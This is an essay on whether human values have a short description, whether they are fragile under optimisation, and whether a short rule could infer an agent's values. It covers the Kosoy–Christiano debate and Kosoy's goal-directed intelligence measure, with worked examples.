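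They also cite an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained the choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed over the rejected photograph. Few participants noticed, and the rest gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One said he liked her smile, although he had picked a solemn face. This is evidence that people know little about their own preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences have no short description, because a short function can still be hard to discover. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, fits on one line, but nobody wrote it down until the seventeenth century.

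The evidence from neuroscience is more direct because it concerns how brains compute value. Muehlhauser and Helm describe separate systems for habits and planning, valuations that combine many properties of an object, and values that shift with a reference point, such as what a person already owns. But they suggest that the planning system might contain a more consistent utility function that the other systems obscure, and they concede that the values people would hold after reflection "might be simpler and easier to specify".

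Heylighen argues that someone buying a product may care about price, safety, elegance, reliability, sustainability and much else, but cannot say exactly how much each one counts. The weights themselves would take little space, since 24 weights at ten bits each come to 240 bits. A program that recognises elegance would take far more. Heylighen also argues that a complete utility function is impossible because there are too many possible outcomes for any computer to evaluate. This second argument concerns running time and does not show that the function has a long description.

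Arbital also argues against attempts to compress human values on the general ground that few strings have a description much shorter than themselves. This argument treats all strings as equally likely, as if they were produced by coin tosses, and that assumption is doubtful for values. The Solomonoff prior instead gives more probability to strings with short descriptions. So the case that human values are complex rests mainly on the variety of things people care about and on the failure of the simple theories tried so far.

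### Whether a small error loses everything

Yudkowsky adds that value is fragile, meaning that a small mistake in specifying it can lose almost all of it. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings of discovery and love but does not care whether they correspond to anything real. A third example is an unconscious machine that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he is unsure whether such a machine is possible. He thinks several omissions, though not all, would be this bad. *In Praise of Boredom* says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would eliminate most of the future's expected value. Arbital gives the example of an AI that has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and might achieve 0% of the value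 instead of 95%. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has such a definition.

Human values could be complex without being fragile. Suppose a future has twenty good features, each scored from 0 to 1. If its value is the average of the scores, a designer who forgets one feature loses at most 5% of the maximum value. If its value is their product, forgetting one feature can reduce the value to zero. The two formulas are about equally long, so we cannot tell from description length which kind of value people have.

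The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay *An even deeper atheism*, looks for a general argument that value is fragile. He notes Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. The closest thing to a formal argument he has seen is "extremal Goodhart", a version of the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. A slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the right one among familiar options, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger set, where the two functions may no longer be related. The option that scores highest on the wrong function could then score no better on the right one than a random arrangement of matter, which is worthless to people.

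Carlsmith does not find this argument conclusive, because it needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. He also points out that it applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of pleasant illusions. If any difference in values is fatal under extreme optimisation, these friends are as dangerous to the future Yudkowsky wants as a machine that only maximises paperclips. People might come to agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith regards that as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. He expects many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximiser would, which suggests that at least some differences in values are tolerable.

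The claim is also ambiguous, as *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* explains. It may mean that every wrong goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimisation, which could be very high for some goals. It may also mean that a single level of optimisation is dangerous for every wrong goal, which is a much stronger claim.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove exact results about what can happen when researchers check that an agent's values resemble human values and then let it optimise without limit. In one example, the agent controls two railway switches. People rate letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning one of them at 0.7 or 0.4, and turning both, which causes a crash, at 0. The agent agrees except that it rates the crash at 1, so it crashes the trains. In any finite world where people do not rate any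 state as perfect, a check that tolerates disagreement about even one state will let through some function this bad. If people rate some states as perfect, the check can tolerate more disagreement.

In a continuous world, a utility function can disagree with human values on an arbitrarily small share of states and still be catastrophic, because it can match them almost everywhere and have a thin spike of high utility at the worst state. An agent that values all the right things can also go wrong if it trades them off at the wrong rate. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

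These theorems show that bad functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal summary of the work, Cross considers assigning higher probability to simpler functions. The chance of catastrophe then depends on which universal machine is used, and some machines make that chance arbitrarily large or small. Leike and Hutter found the same kind of dependence in AIXI.

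The railway example also shows why program length is a poor measure of error. A program for the agent's values can be the program for human values with one exception added, which makes it only slightly longer. Limiting the size of each error gives much better protection. If the agent's score for every state is within 0.01 of the human score, the state it likes best can be at most 0.02 worse than the best one available. Cross accepts that such a limit excludes the worst cases but doubts that researchers could guarantee it for every state.

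### An upper limit in bits

The complexity thesis is about the length of U, and the inequality that Hutter lists for the output of a rule puts a ceiling on it. If D is data about people that is sufficient to determine their values, and E is an extraction rule that turns D into U, then, up to a constant,

K(U) ≤ K(D) + K(E).

The human genome gives a rough upper limit on the size of the inherited part of D, because whatever people inherit through their genes about what to want has to fit in it. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits, so the total is 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes.

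The figure leaves out the cell, the womb and the laws of chemistry, without which a genome does not develop into a person, so D or E has to describe these too. E must also find the values in the resulting brain. The genome also contains nothing that a person learns. A video call at a million bits per second transmits 6.2 billion bits in less than two hours, so years of childhood experience could contain far more. Most of what a child sees probably has no effect on its values, but nobody knows how much does.

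A high upper bound on the length of U doesn't show that U is long. A detailed photograph of the heating controller might take up millions of bits. A rule that worked out the controller's goal from the photograph would then give an upper bound of millions of bits, even though the controller's U takes one line. Much of the genome likewise has to do with body parts such as livers and fingernails. At perhaps 24,000 bits per page, the genome is as long as about 250,000 pages of Python, so the bound it gives allows a U of one page or of 100,000 pages.

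U could even have a very short description in the strict sense, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Arbital considers a small program that finds human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until one produces a species like ours. Such a program would need an enormous amount of computing power and would create and discard billions of thinking beings. Arbital therefore restricts its thesis to descriptions that developers could acceptably use. Such a program would not refute the restricted thesis, which is no longer simply a claim about K(U).

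### Complex outcomes from simple values

The complexity of what people build and do, such as cities full of libraries and orchestras, does not prove that their utility function has a long description. Wei Dai warns in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) that simple values need not lead to simple outcomes. A machine whose only goal is to prove the four-colour theorem has a goal that can be stated in one line, but the known proofs are enormously long. Natural selection likewise has a simple criterion, reproductive success, and has produced peacocks and coral reefs.

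Wei Dai's main argument goes in the other direction. He imagines an alien with every human value and one more, an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. As long as it can't do this, the alien lives much like anyone else. If a superintelligent machine carries out its wishes, the universe becomes very simple, even though the alien's values are more complex than ours.

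Humans may be a little like this alien. Most of their desires need only modest resources, and perhaps only a few would need more than that once people had a whole galaxy to use. If so, a machine with only those few values might achieve nearly everything people want, and programmers might be able to write them down by hand. Wei Dai notes that this works only if the values are added together. If a value that needs few resources is instead multiplied by the others, leaving it out could ruin the result.

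### Few drives and a great deal of learning

Some people interested in brain-like AI think that human values are basically simple. On their view, evolution gave people a few simple drives, such as curiosity and a desire to control their surroundings, and a general ability to learn everything else. They argue that a long list of innate drives is unlikely because evolution had to encode them in a small number of bits. One supporter concedes that the drives must be more complex than the simplest workable ones, because people have to find partners, stay together and raise children, and nobody works out how to do this from first principles.

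Whether this contradicts the complexity thesis depends on what counts as a value. Suppose a woman started playing the cello to please her parents and now loves it. If the cello is still only a means to approval, her love of it reflects a belief about how to get approval, and her utility function can be as short as a description of her innate drives. But if she would turn down a pill that gave her the same approval without the music, she wants the cello for its own sake. Her adult utility function then includes information from her life, which can be complex even if her innate drives have a short description. The simple-drives view is therefore more plausible as an account of where values come from than as an estimate of K(U) for an adult.

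A commenter on Wei Dai's post gave a different reason to doubt the complexity thesis. He said the thesis fits naturally with the belief that morality depends on human nature, while moral realists, who think moral truths hold independently of what people want, tend to expect simple principles. He thought LessWrong was far too confident that realism is false, since 56.3% of philosophers in one survey accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7% rejected it or leaned against it. Another commenter replied that the split among specialists was only 42.5% to 38.2%. Even if realism is true, U might still be long, because a realist can hold that every item on Frankena's list is valuable in itself.

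### What the thesis leaves open

The complexity thesis denies that U itself is short but leaves open whether the extraction rule is. Arbital rules out only a "simple and non-meta solution", and its author explained in a comment that "meta" covers designs in which a machine works out its goal from people instead of starting with a finished one. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend a design of this kind, based on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

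Even if human values have no short description, U could still summarise behaviour well, because even a utility function of a billion bits would be far shorter than a list of what a person would do after every possible history.

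## The view that the rule for finding an agent's values is short

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, is the main defender of the view that a short extraction rule could find human values, given enough data about people. She does not dispute the complexity thesis, since she calls humans' particular goals a complex accident of evolution. But she thinks the general relation between an agent and its goals is simple.

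Kosoy first argued for this in the comments on *Notes from a Conversation on Act-Based and Goal-Directed Systems*, a post by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2016) listed the post as new on 5 March. Taylor doubted that anyone could give a machine a goal by pointing at a concept inside the machine's model of the world. Kosoy proposed that researchers first define mathematically what it means for a physical agent to have a given value system, then use the definition to write a procedure that finds any such agent's values. The procedure could work from the agent's behaviour, its source code or both. Kosoy thought it too risky to wait for a complete computer emulation of a human brain, so she expected the procedure to rely at least partly on behaviour.

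### The alien-species argument

Taylor replied that the plan requires a model of human imperfections as well as of rational behaviour, and that building one would look more like a huge programme of psychology than like decision theory. Kosoy answered with a thought experiment in which people discover a species of intelligent aliens, the Zerg, whose values and cognitive biases differ from ours. The Zerg are easy to reach and cooperate fully, and thousands of brilliant researchers study them for many generations. Kosoy thinks the researchers would probably reach a satisfactory understanding of Zerg values.

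They could then do the same with a second species and a third. She argues that the work would by then resemble discovering physical laws. Solomonoff induction specifies mathematically how to infer laws from observations, so a mathematical specification of how to infer values should exist too. If researchers can state what would count as success in the psychology, they can put that criterion into the machine's goal and leave the psychology itself to the machine.

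Kosoy also suggests that if humans could not understand Zerg values even in principle, then perhaps nobody can know the values of anyone unlike themselves, and one person could not know another's even approximately. She compares this view to believing that you are the only conscious being, which is hard to disprove but very unlikely. She adds that an approximation would be enough, as long as it is precise enough for a machine to bring about a very good future.

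The thought experiment is better evidence that a procedure for finding Zerg values exists than that the procedure is short. One such procedure is to simulate the researchers, with their libraries and their students. A program for that has to describe a great many human minds, so it gives only a loose upper bound on K(E), the length of the extraction rule. The researchers might also rely on a human sense of what is worth wanting, and a team of Zerg who studied humans in the same way might then settle on a different rule. The case for a short rule therefore depends on the comparison with physics, which assumes that the researchers would uncover a regularity that any competent observer could find.

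Kosoy stated this assumption explicitly in 2022, in a comment on Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal. Yudkowsky had written that people's real values are too weird and complicated to teach to a machine on the first try. Kosoy replied that a big part of the task, finding another agent and working out its values, is neither weird nor complicated. She considers "agents" and "values" natural concepts, and connects this to Yudkowsky's own claim that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated cognitive machines work. She hopes to formulate the relation between agents and values precisely in mathematics and hard-code it into an AI's design.

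AIXI gives some support to the idea of a simple core, since its definition fits in a few lines and one version accepts any suitable utility function. But that definition derives behaviour from a goal, while extraction has to derive the goal from behaviour. For a finite problem, a few more lines of code can reverse such a rule by trying utility functions until one would have produced the observed behaviour. Many functions pass this test, including the trivial one, so a working extraction rule also needs a criterion for choosing the right one.

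A natural concept of wanting might also differ from the ordinary one. Another commenter asked Kosoy about a mind that feels more and less pleasant states but has no mechanism for choosing actions. She answered that it wants nothing in the natural sense, although the human notion of wanting might still apply to it. She argues that an AI should follow the natural sense because people under ideal conditions would come to act on it and build such an AI themselves. She also says this convergence holds more or less by definition, so it gives little independent reason to think the natural concept covers everything people care about.

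### How the analogy with physics could fail

Taylor pointed out that a wrong procedure for extracting values, unlike a wrong theory in physics, does not eventually produce a wrong prediction that reveals the error. The designers would therefore have to get the whole theory right the first time, including the decision theory and the prior. A model that only predicts what people will do in the short term can also be wrong, but its users can check its predictions against what people do.

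Kosoy agreed that testing is very hard. She suggested asking a superintelligent mathematical oracle which of two precisely specified scenarios the extracted function ranks higher, then checking whether the answer looks right. She conceded that this works only for simple scenarios, but thought such tests would count for more if researchers also had principled reasons to trust the function. In her story the researchers have some feedback, because the Zerg are cooperative and can say when a guess about their values is wrong. A formal version would have to include those answers and a rule for how far to trust them, since even cooperative people can be wrong about their own choices, like the men who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had in fact rejected.

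Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the discussion, found the comparison with Solomonoff induction strange for another reason. He already took powerful methods of inference for granted. He thought the missing part was a statement of the problem to apply them to, and he did not expect progress in AI to produce one.

Kosoy expects the extraction rule's answer to depend on choices like that of the universal machine in Solomonoff induction, but she expects all "non-contrived" choices to give utility functions similar enough that a machine maximising any of them would produce an excellent future. The analogy with Solomonoff induction is weak here, because a poor choice of universal machine can do lasting harm to an agent such as AIXI, though not to Solomonoff's predictor. Natural choices might not diverge so badly, but the railway example showed that similarity between utility functions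 is not enough for safety.

### Utility as a standard for decisions

Christiano said he doubted the plan even without considering aliens, because he did not think that any map from states of affairs to how much he likes them represents even his own behaviour well. Kosoy called this beside the point, because it is unclear what representing behaviour well means. She wants a utility function to be a standard for telling better decisions from worse ones, and a standard can be correct even if people often fall short of it.

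Kosoy's evidence is the way people talk about their errors. People commonly call behaviour that conflicts with maximising a utility function a "cognitive bias", which suggests that something is wrong with it. Those who notice a bias in themselves usually think that they did something stupid and should have acted differently, rather than that they don't know what they want. She therefore expects a method for finding U to divide behaviour into a rational part and an irrational part.

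On this reading, the trivial utility function is clearly wrong, because it makes every action optimal, so that nobody could make a mistake. But a bias conflicts with maximising utility only if we have already ruled out such functions.

Separating the rational and irrational parts is also the hardest step. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay Kosoy quoted in the discussion, Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy problem because data and computing power are not limited, but he thinks it is still wide open.

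More accurate models are usually better, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. To make better decisions than the person does, the machine needs a model of mistakes, which determines which parts of the person's behaviour to ignore. Existing models of mistakes are simple. Some add random noise to observations of an expert, and others assume that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions. Christiano thinks these models can work for driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He expects a full model of human imperfections to be about as hard to write down as a full model of human behaviour.

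If the extraction rule has to contain a model of human mistakes, the rule is long. Kosoy's position requires that the rule contain only a general account of what a mistake is, and that the details of human mistakes come from the data. She also suspects that there are fewer mistakes to explain than people think, because much apparent irrationality is rational but deceptive behaviour, and the deception extends to people's inner monologue. She cites no experiments for this.

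### Scoring an agent against every possible goal

To formalize this, Kosoy planned to define I(A, U), a measure of how intelligently an agent A acts if its goal is U. Unlike with Legg–Hutter intelligence, an observer could score the same agent against different goals. A machine that is very good at making paperclips would score high if U counts paperclips and low if U counts staples. The observer would work out what the agent wants by looking for the U with a high score.

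In 2016 Kosoy had no finished definition. She did not yet know whether some utility functions should start with a higher probability than others, or whether the observer must infer the agent's beliefs along with its goal. Some such restriction is needed to rule out the trivial function, and her later measure, goal-directed intelligence, adds one. The plan also needed a theory of agents that are part of the physical world. Kosoy and Appel later proposed one in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*.

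Christiano was sceptical that maximising I(A, U) would produce a satisfactory U. He writes in the essay that a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone is looking for. People who use contraception seem to be poor maximisers of reproductive success, so this candidate might score poorly on the measure. But an observer could also excuse contraception as an error by minds that evolved without it, so the verdict depends on what the observer counts as a mistake.

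### The committee

Christiano asked Kosoy to apply her method to a committee. He thought the right answer should be some bargain among the members, and he did not see how to find it by asking which preferences the committee satisfies most effectively.

Kosoy began with a committee that is Pareto-efficient, which means that no available policy would make one member better off without making another worse off. She also let the members choose between policies by lottery. Under these conditions there are weights c₁, …, cₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that the committee's policy maximises

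c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ,

where u₁ is the first member's utility function, and so on. The committee thus behaves like a single agent.

Suppose two housemates, Ann and Ben, have to agree on when to heat their home. Ann gets cold easily, and Ben worries about the bill.

| Plan | Utility for Ann | Utility for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Heat all day | 10 | 0 |
| Heat mornings and evenings | 9 | 3 |
| Heat evenings only | 7 | 6 |
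| No heating | 0 | 10 |

Ann and Ben choose to heat only in the evenings. If Ann's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the weighted sum for this plan is 7w + 6(1 − w), or 6 + w. Heating mornings and evenings gives 3 + 6w, which is no higher if w is at most 0.6. No heating gives 10 − 10w, which is no higher if w is at least 4/11, or about 0.36. Heating all day gives 10w, which is lower throughout this range. Any weight from 4/11 to 0.6 therefore makes the household look like one agent with one utility function.

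Without the option of heating mornings and evenings, the upper limit would have been 0.67. Kosoy relies on this kind of narrowing. As choices become more complex, fewer utility functions fit all of them, and the observer can take one from the middle of the remaining set. She asserts without proof that the set generally becomes small enough. The narrowing also requires a fixed list of outcomes, which excludes the trivial function.

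Kosoy herself noticed another difficulty. A superintelligent machine would have options that the committee never had, and the inferred weights may not lead to the bargain that the members would strike over those new options. Suppose Ann and Ben use Nash bargaining, which selects the option with the highest product of the members' gains. Gains are measured from what each member would get without an agreement, which is 0 here. Heating in the evenings wins with 7 × 6 = 42. A machine then finds two new plans, one worth 12 to Ann and 6 to Ben, the other worth 20 to Ann and 1 to Ben. Nash bargaining selects the first, with a product of 72 against 20. A machine that has inferred equal weights would choose the second, with a weighted sum of 10.5 against 9, and leave Ben much worse off than before. Both results are Pareto-efficient, and Kosoy was unsure how serious the flaw is.

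Christiano agreed that, given suitable consistency conditions, rational agents eventually converge on behaviour that is optimal for some utility function. But he objected that Kosoy had assumed the convergence was already complete, when almost no real committee has reached an efficient compromise. Suppose Ann and Ben leave the heating on all night because each wrongly believes that the other wants it. Heating only in the evenings would be better for both, so no weighting of their utilities makes the all-night plan best. To find their bargain, an observer has to work out what they would agree on if they talked, and Christiano saw no way to do this except to infer how they would deliberate and run that process.

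Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, described a pressure towards coherence that gives reason to expect agents to become more consistent over time. However, this does not help an observer find an agent's values from only the inconsistent decisions it makes today.

### The homeopathic pill

Kosoy replied that the right method would recover the results of long deliberation without anyone describing the setting for that deliberation. She models an imperfect agent as a rational one with limited computing power and poor initial assumptions about matters it has not thought through. In this model, an agent can have a single utility function and still make inconsistent decisions, because its thinking is unfinished.

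Her example is a sick person who must choose between a conventional pill and a homeopathic one, and who wants whichever works. A double-blind trial has favoured the conventional pill, and the trial's result in fact always matches the truth. The person starts out 90% confident in homeopathy and has not considered how trials relate to what works.

When the person has no time to think, the trial seems irrelevant and the homeopathic pill seems to have a 90% chance of being the right one. Given time, the person realises that the trial shows which pill works, and takes the conventional one. If there is time to think in only one illness out of ten, the person will take the homeopathic pill nine times and the conventional pill once, and an observer who only counts these choices will conclude that the person prefers homeopathic pills.

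Kosoy's method looks for a utility function and a set of initial beliefs that together explain all ten choices. A person who wants the pill that works but starts with a mistaken belief fits them all. The hurried choices make sense only because the person still thinks the trial might have been misleading. In the example, the trial can't be misleading, so the method drops the worlds where it is when it applies the utility function to reality. In the remaining worlds, conventional medicine works whenever the trial favours it, and the extracted function ranks the conventional pill higher.

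The same ten choices also fit another explanation, that the person might like homeopathic pills when rushed and conventional ones when not. Kosoy conceded that searching for a utility function and a set of beliefs at the same time can overfit, meaning that it can find a wrong explanation that matches the record. She had no complete answer, but she expected the correct formalism to strike a balance, because outside observers find it natural to attribute human values to humans without ever watching them deliberate for long.

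The pill example is also a favourable case, because there is a fact about which pill works and more thinking leads towards it. Wei Dai asked about aliens who believe that their values depend on unsolved philosophical problems, and Kosoy treated this case in the same way. Suppose the Zerg hold red cubes sacred and blue eggs abhorrent, and disagree about blue cubes. If it is a logical fact that with enough time they would classify blue cubes as sacred, then a blue cube already has positive value for them. This works only if every reasonable discussion among the Zerg would reach the same conclusion. If the conclusion depends on which argument they hear first, there is no fact about blue cubes comparable to the fact about which pill works.

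### Mistakes without a single utility function

Christiano calls it an "optimistic assumption" that a person has real values and optimises them imperfectly. Kosoy answered that she could not see how to have a coherent view of the world without it. If there are no such values, she asked, what could make any choice right or wrong, or a future of flourishing people better than one of paperclip factories? She thought that denying an answer exists even in principle would be moral nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. She also thought that it must be possible to infer the values from behaviour, since otherwise they would have to exist on some plane outside the physical universe.

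Christiano responded with several simple models that treat people as something other than imperfect maximisers of fixed preferences. In one, a person consists of interacting processes with different preferences. Research on learning gives this model some support. The lecture notes *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quote the psychologist Dickinson's claim that two separable processes, one goal-directed and one habitual, control instrumental behaviour. Someone who sets out for the beach on a Saturday but drives to the office may have followed the habitual process.

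Preferences may also change over time, or depend on the options available. A diner might order the cheaper of two wines, but switch to the other when the waiter offers a third, more expensive wine. In *context dependent consequentialism*, Gillen and mattmacdermott debate whether goals that depend on context are unstable once an agent reflects on them. If they are, the diner's preference between the first two wines might, with enough thought, stop depending on whether the third is offered.

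In Christiano's last model, people have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, and how they resolve the conflicts depends on the path their reflection takes. A student who reads a defence of eating meat before visiting a slaughterhouse may settle on a different view from one who visits first. Christiano expects the truth about people to be messier than any of these models. He also doubts that a method could extract more about his preferences than his answers to questions would reveal. Those answers would include a great deal, such as which things he would consider bad even if he enjoyed them at the time, but they would not define a utility function.

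In all these models, a choice can still be a mistake, as it was for the driver who wanted to go to the beach. Ann and Ben's all-night heating is a mistake because both rank it below another available plan, even though their rankings don't determine whether heating only in the evenings is better than heating in the mornings and evenings. Similarly, if all of a person's competing processes, and all the paths that reflection might take, favour a flourishing future over paperclip factories, that future is better by the person's own standard. That standard may leave many other comparisons undecided. Such preferences are incomplete in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, so no single utility function represents them.

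Kosoy's dilemma therefore fails as she first stated it. A standard that ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked is neither a utility function nor nihilism, and it can rest entirely on physical facts about people. Such a standard is enough to support her argument from the word "bias".

By 2022 she had moved closer to a weaker claim, that it makes sense to ask what something wants only to the extent that it is an agent. On this view, if humans are partly incoherent, their preferences are only approximately defined, and an approximate answer is enough. Another commenter replied that incoherence might make the task harder without leaving more room for error. They said a person's values might be the outcome of an idealised negotiation among parts of the mind, or the end of a long chain of self-corrections, and either could be complicated and still have to be worked out exactly.

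Kosoy answered that groups of sufficiently rational agents effectively converge on one utility function, and that an agent whose behaviour becomes optimal in the long run probably has a sharply defined utility function in the limit. The committee argument partly supports her answer for competing processes. It does not address path-dependent reflection, in which the same person might converge on different utility functions after different histories.

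Christiano accepted that people would be happy for a machine to maximise some utility functions, and that observing humans is the way to construct one. He rejected only the proposal to find such a function directly by solving an inverse problem on human behaviour. In his own proposal, U is whatever a person would conclude after reflecting for a very long time, and the machine maximises U while remaining uncertain about what it is.

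That is also an extraction rule, and it is short if you don't count the descriptions of the person and the setting for the reflection. If the outcome of reflection depends on the path it takes, the designer's choice of setting will influence the resulting values. Kosoy came to think that some version of hypothetical deliberation might be viable. Much of the remaining argument between them was about whether a machine could compute with a utility function defined in either way.

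## A measure of intelligence that also identifies the agent's goal

Kosoy's 2016 plan for finding an agent's goal still needed a way to avoid always selecting the trivial utility function. Her later measure, goal-directed intelligence, does this by penalizing the goal's description length. When an observer attributes a goal and a set of beliefs to an agent, the agent's score, g, is the number of bits needed to match its success minus the number needed to describe the goal and beliefs. Kosoy wanted to know how much an observer could infer about an agent's goal from its behaviour alone.

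### Two definitions that fail

Under the simplest definition, a policy is goal-directed if it is optimal for some prior and some utility function. Every policy meets this definition, because the observer can choose the policy's trivial utility function, or keep the utility function fixed and choose a dogmatic prior under which any departure from the policy leads to low utility.

An obvious remedy is to allow only simple goals and simple priors. But K depends on the universal machine up to a constant, so no particular number of bits is a natural limit. Kosoy therefore considered a comparison instead. If ζ (zeta) is the prior, the policy should be far more complex than the goal and the beliefs together:

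K(π) ≫ K(U) + K(ζ).

In philosophy, taking the "intentional stance" means explaining behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals. The inequality would mean that describing the agent this way is much shorter than describing its behaviour directly.

An optimal policy cannot satisfy the inequality if a program can compute the policy from U and ζ. Such a program is itself a description of the policy, so K(π) is at most K(U) + K(ζ) plus the length of a fixed routine that finds the best action. K measures a program's length and not its running time, so by this measure a perfect chess player is hardly more complex than the rules of chess.

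### Charging for computation

Kosoy's first fix was to count computation as well as description length. Playing perfect chess by brute-force search takes vastly more computation than checking who has won, so a measure that includes computation can distinguish the player from its goal.

She represents an agent as a machine with a finite set S of internal states. At each step the machine takes in an observation, changes state and produces an action. A circuit of logic gates, R, carries out each step. A program, P, runs once before the agent starts to act and prints R. If the agent is a neural network, running P corresponds to training it and running R to using it.

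The cost C of an agent is the lowest total that any such program achieves on

|P| + p₁ · log |R| + p₂ · max(depth of R, log |S|) + p₃ · log(time of P) + p₄ · (memory of P).

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits and |R| is the number of gates in the circuit R. The depth of R is the longest chain of gates that a signal passes through. The coefficients p₁ to p₄ weight the different resources relative to one bit of program, and Kosoy does not specify their values.

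The logarithms put time on the same scale as program length. Suppose an agent needs a 40-bit password. Its programmer can write the password into the program, which adds 40 bits, or have the program try all 2⁴⁰ possibilities. The search takes about a trillion steps, but the logarithm of 2⁴⁰ is 40, so if the logarithm of time has a weight of 1, the search counts about as much as the 40 extra bits.

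Kosoy applies the same cost to utility functions. A program for U prints a discount rate γ, a circuit that keeps a running summary of the history, and a circuit that turns the summary into a reward. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, then

U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where the factor 1 − γ keeps U between 0 and 1 when the rewards are. The cost C(U) therefore includes the work of evaluating the goal as well as the length of its description.

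C also applies to environments, which gives a default prior, ζ₀, that assigns every program that prints a valid environment a probability proportional to 2^(−C). This resembles the Solomonoff prior, except that it gives less weight to environments that take more computation, as well as to those with longer descriptions.

### The definition

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some utility function U and some prior ζ, every policy π′ that does as well as π satisfies

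C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g.

"Does as well" means that π′ has at least as high an expected utility as π, where U is the utility function and ζ gives the beliefs used to compute the expectation. C(π′) is the complexity of a policy that matches the agent, C(U) is the penalty for the complexity of the goal, and D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is the penalty for beliefs that diverge from ζ₀. The condition covers every policy that does as well, so needless complexity doesn't raise an agent's score. If a simpler program would achieve the same results, the score uses that program's complexity instead of the agent's.

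D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability assignments differ. It is the sum over hypotheses i of ζ₀(i) · log(ζ₀(i)/ζ(i)), where ζ₀(i) and ζ(i) are the weights that ζ₀ and ζ give to i. The divergence is 0 if the two assignments are identical, and infinite if ζ gives zero weight to a hypothesis that has positive weight under ζ₀. A commenter worried that it would be infinite for many ordinary beliefs. Kosoy explained that one can split the same prior into hypotheses in many ways, and that she means the smallest divergence over all these splits.

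The definition prevents an observer from cheating by hiding the policy in the utility function. Kosoy says it also prevents hiding the policy in the prior, but the formula as written does not seem to do so. For example, a prior could give 99% to an environment that punishes any departure from some policy, and divide the remaining 1% in the same way as ζ₀. Each hypothesis in ζ₀ keeps at least a hundredth of its weight, so the divergence is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however complicated the policy is. An observer could therefore hide a million-bit table of random actions in the prior while adding less than 7 bits of divergence, and the table would get a very high score. Kosoy's 2023 version fixes this by penalizing the length of the prior's whole description.

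### A worked example

Suppose a machine plays a board game extremely well. Stating the rules and what counts as a win takes 40 bits, and stating the machine's beliefs about its opponents takes 60. Suppose also that we measure a policy's complexity by adding its program length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, ignoring memory. The least complex policy that wins as often is a 120-bit search program that runs for about 2²⁸⁰ steps. Its complexity is 120 + 280 = 400 bits, so g is 400 − 40 − 60 = 300.

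Measured by program length alone, the policy's complexity would be 120 bits and the difference would be only 20, the length of the instruction to search. The other 280 bits come from the computation needed to play well.

The observer can try other goals on the same machine:

| Proposed goal | Cost of goal | Cost of beliefs | Cheapest policy that does as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the game | 40 | 60 | 400 | 300 |
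| Lose the game | 40 | 60 | 10 | −90 |
| Do exactly what this machine does | about 400 | 0 | 400 | about 0 |
| None: all histories are equally good | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The machine hardly ever loses, so if the goal is to lose, a policy that resigns at once does at least as well and takes very few bits to describe. The trivial utility function takes about as many bits to describe as the machine, because evaluating it means running the machine's own search to check each move. If the observer also kept the 60 bits of beliefs, the difference would fall to −60. The machine's score is 300, the highest number in the last column, and that row gives the best guess at the machine's goal. The row with no goal also shows that no policy scores much below 0.

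A commenter noted that the trivial function only adds a small wrapper to the policy, and asked Kosoy whether the measure used this overhead to tell agents from non-agents. Kosoy replied that the overhead is far too large for her purposes. To count as an explanation, a goal must have a much shorter description than the policy, so the overhead should be "substantially negative".

The commenter then argued that this could never happen, because the wrapper turns a reward function back into a policy with almost no overhead, so any way of shortening the reward function should shorten the policy equally. Kosoy agreed about the trivial function but said the argument fails for others. The goal "win the game" doesn't specify the best opening move, so recovering the policy from it takes the whole search.

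An agent can pursue a goal very successfully and still have a low score. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing objects from piles, and whoever takes the last one wins. In 1901 the mathematician Charles Bouton published a rule that gives the winning move with a little binary arithmetic. The rule is hardly longer to describe than the goal, so a perfect Nim player has a g near 0, even if it finds its moves by searching every continuation. The heating controller's score is also near 0, since "on when cold, off otherwise" is at least as short as any statement of its goal. The measure can therefore identify an agent's goal only when no program about as short as the goal's description can match the agent's success.

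Nim also shows how hard g is to calculate. Anyone who assessed a Nim player in 1900 would have overestimated its score, because nobody knew the simple policy. To show that a goal has a high difference, one must prove that no simple policy exists, and such proofs are notoriously difficult. Kosoy lists the computational complexity of evaluating g as an open problem, even for an observer who has the agent's program.

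### Optimisation power

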